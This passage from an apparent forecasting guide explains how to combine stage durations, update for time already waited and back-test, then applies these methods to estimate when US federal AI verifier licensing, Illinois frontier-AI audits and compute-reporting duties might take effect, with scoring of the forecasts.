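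### Step 5: add up the stages

Many forecasts cover stages that happen in sequence, such as writing a rule and then issuing the first license. If two independent stages each have a lognormal duration with a median of two years and a σ of 1, the median total is 4.9 years rather than four, because a stage can run over by much more than it can finish early.

Stages are seldom fully independent, because the same opponents, staff shortages and changes of government can slow more than one of them. If the durations of two stages were perfectly correlated, a case with the median duration in one would also have the median duration in the other, and the two medians would add up to the median total.

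| Two stages, each with a median of 2 years | 10% chance of finishing within | Median | 10% chance of taking longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.9 years | 4.9 years | 13 years |
| Perfectly correlated | 1.1 years | 4.0 years | 14.4 years |

Correlation therefore makes the total less predictable, even though it lowers the median. The mean is 6.6 years in both rows.

No exact formula exists for the sum of two lognormals. *Approximating the Sum of Correlated Lognormals* (2015) approximates the sum for two variables with a correlation of 0.5, but simulation is easier. The forecaster draws a random duration for each stage, adds them, repeats this thousands of times and sorts the totals. GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates* simulates a house-building schedule using minimum, most likely and maximum durations for each task.

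The same four slow rules give only a hint of how the lengths of the two stages are correlated. Their median time was 30.5 months from statute to proposal and 20.5 months from proposal to final rule. Those medians sum to 51 months, while the median total was at least 54. Part 53 took by far the longest to reach a proposal but was among the quickest from proposal to final rule, so the two durations were not obviously correlated. Four cases can't show more than that, so it is sensible to run the simulation with correlations of both 0 and 0.5.

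A forecast made by adding medians is recognizable because it lists typical durations and ends with a single date, with no range around it.

### Step 6: update for the time already waited

If a case is still undecided after x years, the forecaster should rule out all durations shorter than x. The chance that the case lasts at least y more years is then S(x + y)/S(x). *Conditional recurrence-free survival after curative esophagectomy* uses this ratio to estimate how cancer patients' prospects change after each year without a relapse.

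In the Kaplan-Meier table, S is 0.56 after four years and 0.30 after seven. A rule unfinished after four years therefore has a 53 percent chance (0.30/0.56) of still being unfinished after seven. The Dodd-Frank lognormal gives 59 percent.

Under the lognormal, the expected remaining wait can stay about the same even after years without a rule. The median wait is 3.8 years on the day the law passes. After four years without a rule, the median remaining wait is still about four years, because the quick cases have dropped out and the slow ones are left. The chance that no rule ever comes also rises. If it was 20 percent at the start, it is 45 percent after four years (0.20 divided by the 0.44 of the original probability that remains). The Dodd-Frank rules behaved much as the lognormal implies. Of the 190 that were unfinished after four years, agencies finished 66, or 35 percent, in the next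 two years, compared with 31 percent under the lognormal.

How far a rule has progressed is better evidence of when it will be published than how long it has already taken. A rule that has reached the White House for final review is usually months from publication, whatever its age, so the forecaster should then use the time past rules took from that stage to publication.

A common mistake is to subtract the time already waited from the original median, which would make a four-year-old rule due immediately. The expected date then stays a few months away and keeps being pushed back, much as CISA's targets for the cyber incident rule were.

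### Step 7: test the method on a known case

Back-testing means applying the method to a case whose outcome is now known, using only the data available when the case began. The stablecoin case began when the law passed on July 18, 2025. By then, agencies had started the other eight rules in the table and finished four of them. They completed the Pentagon's audit rule and Part 53 later. The Kaplan-Meier estimate from that day's data has a median of 52 months and gives a 12.5 percent chance of a final rule by month 15, which is when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency finished its stablecoin rule.

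The method correctly predicted that the agency would probably miss its one-year deadline, but the rule came much sooner than the median. An event with a 12.5 percent chance is not very surprising. A forecaster might also have expected a quick rule, because the law was going to take effect by a fixed date with or without it and an existing regulator was writing it. Adjusting the forecast for these reasons counts only if the forecaster writes down the size of the adjustment before knowing the answer.

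Testing a curve takes several cases, and four of the nine statutes passed after the Dodd-Frank counts end in 2016. On the Dodd-Frank lognormal, the stablecoin rule finished at the 15th percentile, the Pentagon's at the 65th and Part 53 at the 73rd, while the unfinished cyber incident rule has already passed the 58th. The rules would cluster near the top if the curve were far too fast and near the bottom if it were far too slow. Three of the four are above the middle, which would often happen by chance even if the curve were right, and the slower ones may be on the list because their delays drew attention.

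A back-test should use only information that was available on the forecast date. A forecast made as of July 2025, for example, should not use the Pentagon rule's finishing date of September 2025. When a back-test fits almost perfectly, the forecaster has usually either used later information or adjusted the classes and weights until they produced the known answer.

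## Forecasting AI licensing, audits and compute reporting

This section uses past cases to forecast when a US federal agency will first license a private organization to check AI developers' safety measures, whether Illinois will start requiring outside audits on time, and when the federal government will again require companies to report large training runs. All estimates are as of December 5, 2026. The probabilities of actions by Congress, courts and presidents are judgments. Each calculation includes its inputs so that readers can substitute their own.

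### Where Congress stands

The main House proposal is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released on June 4, 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes provisions ranging from AI literacy and workforce training to international standards. The draft would also have blocked many state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This overriding of state law by federal law, called preemption, has become the main sticking point. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged that its preemption clause made it harmful on balance.

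In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and, as of September, no action since the House referred the bill to two committees. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had pushed for a September markup, when a committee amends and votes on a bill. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that he also wanted new language on containing models, after a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In mid-September Trahan and Representative Don Beyer publicly urged House leaders to act at once. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by then. Trahan proposed revisions in November, but the dates below follow the July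 text.

The Senate has moved less. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had been negotiating an AI safety bill. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on September 29 that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session after the November election.

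Much remains undecided, including in two newer proposals. On November 19, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a SAFE AI Act but had not yet published the bill text. The act would require safety frameworks, incident reporting and some form of outside check, and would let states adopt stronger rules, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, which would override some state laws and would not require evaluators to be licensed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

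None of these proposals is likely to pass in the few weeks before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, when unfinished bills expire and sponsors must introduce them again. Democrats won control of both chambers in November (Frontier's *After the 2026 Election, AI Enters the Age of Operating Accountability*, 2026), while the presidency stays Republican. The new majority probably makes it easier for a safety bill to get a committee vote and harder for a bill that overrides state laws. But many Republicans want preemption of state laws in return for federal rules, and a bill still needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

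Other bills could lead to licensing by longer routes. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a federal program to test advanced AI. MIRI, an AI safety nonprofit, explains in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that Congress would receive a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and that the plan could include licensing. Congress would then have to pass a second law, so this route hardly affects a forecast for 2030.

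### The FRONTIER Act's own timetable

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply to "large" developers, those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. Only "very large" developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must hire a licensed independent verification organization.

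A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write three rules. They would set minimum contents for safety frameworks, create a licensing system for verification organizations, and establish tests for when a change to a model or framework counts as significant. All three must go through ordinary notice and comment.

The table assumes that the act becomes law on July 1, 2027. The right-hand column uses the durations explained in the first forecast.

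| Duty or power | What has to exist first | Date on the bill's face | Date that history suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override of state laws on the same subjects | Nothing | July 1, 2027 | July 2027 |
| Public report with each new frontier model | Nothing | July 1, 2027 | July 2027 |
| Emergency orders against a dangerous model | A finding by the Commerce Secretary | July 1, 2027 | July 2027 |
| Report of a serious incident within 72 hours | A reporting channel | December 28, 2027 | 2028 |
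| Published safety framework | Nothing | July 1, 2028 | July 2028, unless Congress postpones it |
| Hiring an auditor to check compliance with the framework | Nothing | July 1, 2028 | July 2028, unless Congress postpones it |
| Registration | A form and a fee | July 1, 2028 | Second half of 2028 |
| Rule on licensing verification organizations | Notice and comment | December 28, 2027 | Mid-2030 |
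| First license | The rule and an approved application | No date | Mid-2031 |
| Very large developers must have hired a licensed organization | The first license, plus one year | December 28, 2028 at the earliest | Mid-2032 |
| First assessment report | The hiring, plus up to six months | June 28, 2029 at the earliest | Around the end of 2032 |

The act would therefore create two outside checks on very different timetables. The compliance audit requirement would take effect without further rulemaking. The auditor must be competent and have no financial ties to the developer, but needs no license and checks only whether the company followed its own framework. A licensed organization would judge whether the framework is good enough. Licensing depends on a rule and a new office, and the bill sets no deadline for the first license.

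A developer would also have to publish a framework after one year even if the agency had not written its rule. The section that creates this duty lists its own requirements and does not refer to the rule, although the official *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes frameworks as having to meet the rule's minimum requirements. Registration is less certain, because the Under Secretary must prescribe the form and charge a fee.

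Preemption starts on the day of enactment, with no transition period. If the act passed in July 2027, Illinois could not enforce the audits it has scheduled for January 2028, and the federal audit duty would begin in July 2028. If the act passed in July 2028, Illinois audits that had already begun would stop for a year. The clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations", so a state could argue that a duty already in force is not new. However, the official summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, which suggests that the clause covers existing duties too.

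### Forecast 1: the first federal license

The question resolves yes when a US federal agency licenses a private organization to assess how an AI developer manages catastrophic risk, under a law or rule that requires a license for such assessments. The evidence would be a Federal Register notice or the agency's public list of licensees. Voluntary accreditations and contracts to test models for the government would not count.

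Three things have to happen, and the forecast makes a separate assumption about each. The first is that Congress enacts any law regulating frontier AI safety. The assumed chance is 15 percent in 2027, 20 percent in 2028 and 15 percent across 2029 and 2030, for a total of 50 percent by the end of 2030. The forecast also assumes a 40 percent chance that such a law would require licensed verifiers. The FRONTIER Act includes that requirement, Anthropic's bill does not, and the SAFE AI Act outline leaves it open.

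| When a law passes | Any frontier AI safety law | With licensed verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 6% |
| 2028 | 20% | 8% |
| 2029–2030 | 15% | 6% |

The second is the licensing rule. About a fifth of the Dodd-Frank rules had not been proposed after six years, so the calculation gives a 20 percent chance that no rule ever appears. If one does, the median wait is three years, which is between the 2.6 years for Dodd-Frank rules, on the curve that allows for a fifth never appearing, and the 3.5 years for finished rules that set up new regulatory systems. The spread, σ, is 0.85, close to the Dodd-Frank value.

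The third is the wait from the rule to the first license, which has a median of nine months and a σ of 0.7. Europe took 14 months from opening applications to qualifying its first medical device assessor, while the US board that oversees company auditors registered almost 600 firms within six months.

Adding the two waits as independent lognormal durations gives a median of 4.0 years from statute to first license, with an 80 percent range of 1.8 to 10 years. If a law passed in July 2027, the median date for the first license would be July 2031, with an 80 percent range from spring 2029 to mid-2037. These dates apply only if a law passes and a rule eventually follows.

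The unconditional chance is much smaller. For simplicity, the calculation dates laws to mid-2027, mid-2028 and the start of 2030. A law from mid-2027 would be 3.5 years old at the end of 2030, and 42 percent of the cases that ever produce a license would have done so by that age. It contributes 0.06 × 0.8 × 0.42, or 2.0 percent. A law from mid-2028 would be 2.5 years old, enough time for 23 percent of such cases, and adds 1.5 percent. Later laws add almost nothing by the end of 2030.

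| First license issued by the end of | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.3% |
| 2030 | 4% |
| 2032 | 9% |
| 2035 | 13% |

The most likely outcome through 2035 is therefore no federal license, and the forecast has no unconditional median date. Laws passed after 2030 would raise the 2035 figure slightly. The political inputs are the weakest. Doubling the chance that a law includes licensing would double every number in the table, while shortening the median time for the rule by a year would raise the 2030 figure by only about two points.

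### Forecast 2: whether Illinois audits start on time

Illinois's SB 315 is the only enacted US law that requires outside safety audits of frontier developers. The question resolves yes if, on January 31, 2028, the audit duty is legally in force and no statute, court order or official announcement has postponed, suspended or replaced it. The resolution does not depend on whether any developer has finished an audit by then.

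| What could stop it by January 31, 2028 | Chance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A federal law overrides it | 9% | 15% chance of a law in 2027, 60% chance that it blocks state audits at once |
| Illinois lawmakers postpone, weaken or drop it | 25% | Two of five self-executing AI laws and four of five earlier audit systems slipped |
| A court blocks it | 8% | Judgment |

If these risks are independent, the chance that the duty starts on time is 0.91 × 0.75 × 0.92, or 63 percent.

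The 25 percent estimate is below the 40 to 80 percent that history alone would suggest. Earlier audit systems were delayed mainly because thousands of small firms objected or too few auditors had qualified. Illinois's duty falls on a handful of very rich companies, much like the European audits of large online platforms, which started on time. The companies that signed the White House accord have also promised to hire outside auditors. One reason for a higher estimate is that California's 2025 law and New York's amended one both left out audits that earlier versions had contained, which shows that legislators are willing to give up this duty.

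Plaintiffs could argue that a state may not regulate how companies elsewhere build their models, or that requiring companies to publish findings compels speech. Companies that publicly support the law have less reason to sue, which keeps the estimate low.

The median start date for the Illinois audit duty is January 2028, as scheduled. If Illinois changes the law, there is an assumed 60 percent chance that it only postpones the duty by up to a year. After allowing for federal preemption in 2028, this possibility adds 11 percentage points, bringing the chance that the duty is in force by the end of January 2029 to 74 percent. The 80 percent range runs from January 2028 to no foreseeable start date, because the duty never takes effect on any foreseeable schedule in more than a tenth of outcomes.

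The chance that safety audits will be mandatory somewhere in the United States by January 2029 is slightly higher, because a federal law that ended the Illinois audits would probably require its own, as the FRONTIER Act does. If that happened in about half of the 9 percent of cases, the chance would be just under 80 percent.

### Forecast 3: US compute reporting

How this question resolves depends heavily on its wording, because the FRONTIER Act uses a compute threshold without requiring companies to report compute. A registered developer would file its name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and send quarterly summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It would not have to tell the government when it plans a training run, how much computation the run uses or where its clusters are. The agency could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, so it could not use the registry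 to track smaller runs as training methods improved.

Two versions of the question are therefore useful. The strict version resolves yes if a legally binding federal requirement makes companies report AI training runs above a stated size, or computing clusters above a stated capacity. The broad version also counts any federal duty, such as the FRONTIER Act's registration, that requires only developers above a compute threshold to file regular statements. Promises under the White House accord don't count toward either version.

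| Route | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive action under existing powers | 5% | 10% | 24% |
| New agency rule under existing powers | 0% | 3% | 8% |
| Statute, strict version | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| Statute, broad version | 1% | 16% | 34% |
| **Any route, strict version** | **5%** | **15%** | **33%** |
| **Any route, broad version** | **6%** | **27%** | **54%** |

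Executive action is the quickest route to required reporting. The Commerce Department sent out its survey in January 2024, 88 days after President Biden's order. The estimated chance of a new reporting order is 5 percent a year through 2028, because the current president revoked Biden's order and has since relied on voluntary pledges, but might act after a serious incident. The chance that a new administration orders reports in 2029 or 2030 is an estimated 15 percent. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes strengthening Executive Order 14409, so outside groups are still trying to build on presidential orders.

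The rule has the worst short-term prospects. A new administration would have to start again after the failed 2024 proposal, and new regulatory systems have taken at least 16 months to go from proposal to final rule.

The calculation for the statute uses the first forecast's chances of a law, 35 percent by the end of 2028 and 50 percent by the end of 2030. It assumes a 15 percent chance that the law requires reports on compute, and an 85 percent chance that it requires some regular filing by developers above a threshold. The rest of the adjustment accounts for the delay before a law takes effect, since one passed late in 2028 would not yet bind anyone at the end of that year.

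The totals are calculated as if the three routes were independent. For the strict version in 2030, for example, the chance that none succeeds is 0.76 × 0.92 × 0.95, or about 66 percent. In practice, a disaster would make all three more likely, and a settled policy of voluntary pledges would make all three less likely.

On the strict version, the median is around the end of 2033, assuming a 9 percent chance of a first duty in each year after 2030. The 80 percent range runs from mid-2028 to beyond 2045, which is too far away for the end date to be very informative. On the broad version, the median is the second half of 2030 and the 80 percent range runs from early 2028 to about 2040, assuming a 15 percent chance in each year after 2030.

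### The best case for faster rules

Bullock describes a shift in the policy debate since April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws. Officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI began to take them seriously. Lawmakers now introduce bills within days of an incident. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House proposal to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. If disasters set the pace of regulation, as they did for drugs in 1962, the slow pace of AI legislation over the past decade is a poor guide to the next two years.

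Legislators can also impose duties faster than agencies can, as California's law showed, and the FRONTIER Act copies much of that law's approach. The companies that would have to publish frameworks already have them. The Commerce Department could draw on specialists at its existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A House committee voted in June to put that center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

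AI tools might speed up drafting a rule and sorting public comments. They would help less with White House review, disputes between agencies and preparation for lawsuits, and these probably account for much of the delay in a contested rule.

In the strongest version of this case, Congress would have a 25 percent chance of passing a law in 2027 and a 30 percent chance in 2028, and the law would have a 50 percent chance of including licensing. The median time from statute to first license would fall to two years (σ 0.7), and the chance that no rule appears would fall to 10 percent. The chance of a federal license by the end of 2030 would then be 17 percent instead of 4 percent.

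### The best case for slower rules

Nobody has agreed on what a verifier should measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a blueprint for a federal framework for listing duties that are really a sequence "with unstated prerequisites". The blueprint's most important requirements, including third-party audits and tests for severe risks, rely on methods that do not yet exist. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, also starts from the lack of tests, and argues that the government should license private organizations because someone must invent them quickly. The lack of tests may justify involving private firms, but it is also a reason to expect the first license to take a long time.

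The FRONTIER Act would make the first decision especially hard. To issue a license, the Under Secretary must find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to keep catastrophic risk at acceptable levels. "Acceptable" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which nobody knows how to measure precisely. If a model that the licensee verified later proves unacceptable, the agency must generally revoke the license. These rules would give the official an unusually strong reason to wait for better evidence, much as in Carpenter's model of regulators.

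The FRONTIER Act's incentives also favor delay. Very large developers don't have to hire a verifier until a year after the first license is issued, so each month of delay in issuing it postpones their duty by a month. Until then they can keep releasing models, and states cannot impose the requirement themselves. The stablecoin law gives companies a reason to want the rules finished, because its ban on unlicensed issuers takes effect on a fixed date. The FRONTIER Act's fees would pay for the registry, but the bill provides no money for the licensing office.

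The new law's main rule would probably still be unfinished when the next president takes office in January 2029. If work on the rule starts in mid-2027 and the median time to finish is three years, it has about a one-in-five chance of being final by then, even assuming it is eventually issued.

A pessimist could assume a 10 percent chance of a law in each of 2027 and 2028, a 25 percent chance that it includes licensing, a 35 percent chance that no rule ever appears, and a median time to a license of six years (σ 0.8). The probability of a license by the end of 2030 would then be under 1 percent.

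| First federal license by the end of 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Slower case | under 1% |
| Central forecast | 4% |
| Faster case | 17% |

Politics and agency speed together account for most of the gap between the faster case and the central forecast, and both have to go well for licensing to arrive this decade. With the faster case's laws but the central forecast's delays, the probability would be 7 percent. Agency speed hardly matters for compute reporting, because a president can order a survey under existing law. A forecaster who thinks a major AI incident is likely should therefore raise the estimate for compute reporting much more than the one for licensing.

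### Comparing with prediction platforms

Forecasting sites and prediction markets, such as Metaculus, Kalshi and Polymarket, are a useful check, but their questions usually cover one stage. A market on whether Congress will pass an AI safety law by the end of 2027 should be compared with the 15 percent in the first forecast, not with the chance of a license. If such a market stood at 30 percent and the forecaster adopted that figure without changing the estimates for later years, the chance of a license by the end of 2030 would rise from about 3.6 to 5.6 percent.

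The wording of a market's question needs as much attention as its price. A question about "AI legislation" could resolve yes on a bill that only funds the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Bullis (2026) notes in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members have introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry, so a loosely worded question could resolve yes in many ways. Thinly traded markets deserve less weight. So do markets that resolve years away, because traders must tie up their money and have little reason to correct a price that is a few points off.

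### Events that should change the estimates

The new figures are judgments, and the forecaster should write these adjustments down now so that nobody chooses their size after seeing later news.

| Event | Estimate affected | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A committee in the new Congress approves a bill with licensed verifiers | Licensing law in 2027 or 2028 | From 14% to about 30% |
| One chamber passes such a bill | Same | To about 50% |
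| No committee has approved any frontier AI safety bill by August 2027 | Any such law in 2027 | From 15% to 5% |
| The final text replaces licenses with a competence test | First federal license by 2030 | From 4% to about 1% |
| A law passes with a fixed start date for licensed assessments | Median from statute to first license | From 4 years to about 2.5 |
| A bill that blocks state audits at once passes one chamber in 2027 | Illinois audits on time | From 63% to about 45% |
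| Illinois's 2027 session ends without a change to SB 315 | Same | To about 75% |
| A court temporarily blocks the audit duty | Same | To about 10% |
| A president orders compute reports under existing powers | Strict compute reporting within a year | To about 85% |
| The Commerce Department proposes a new compute-reporting rule | Strict compute reporting within two years | To about 55% |
| An AI system causes mass casualties or very large losses | Broad compute reporting by the end of 2028 | From 27% to 50% or more |

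Forecasters should change their estimates very little in response to announced target dates, letters urging leaders to act, or new outlines without bill text, because these are common and most lead to no further action. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) describes Trahan and Beyer's September appeal, which shows that members of both parties want a vote, but a forecaster could already infer that from the sponsors' names.

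### Scoring the forecasts

The simplest measure for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 stands for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. If the Illinois duty starts on time, the 63 percent forecast scores (1 − 0.63)², or 0.14. If it doesn't, the forecast scores 0.63², or 0.40. A 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

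A forecast of a date needs several such scores. For the first license, the forecaster can score the probabilities that it will be issued by the end of 2028, 2030, 2032 and 2035, then average the scores. If the first license came in 2031, the four scores would be almost 0, almost 0, 0.83 and 0.76, with an average of 0.40. This works even if no license is ever issued, because each probability can still be scored once its date passes.

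The 80 percent range for the time from statute to license needs a different measure, and forecasters often use the interval score, where lower is better. It equals the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, so a narrow range scores well only if the outcome falls in or near it. If the license arrives after four years, a range of 1.8 to 10 years scores 8.2. A forecaster who trusted the bill's deadlines and gave a range of six months to one year would score 0.5 + 10 × 3, or 30.5. If the license arrived on schedule, that range would score only 0.5, much better than the wide one.

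Waiting until 2035 to learn whether the method works is too slow, so each input, which will resolve sooner, should have its own recorded probability. By the end of 2027 we will know whether Congress passed a frontier AI safety law (15 percent), whether Illinois lawmakers changed the audit duty (about 25 percent) and whether a president ordered compute reports (5 percent). Even if none of these happens, that would prove little, because a forecaster who always predicted no change would also have been right. The same inputs should therefore go into a larger set of forecasts on other new rules, in fields where decisions come more often.
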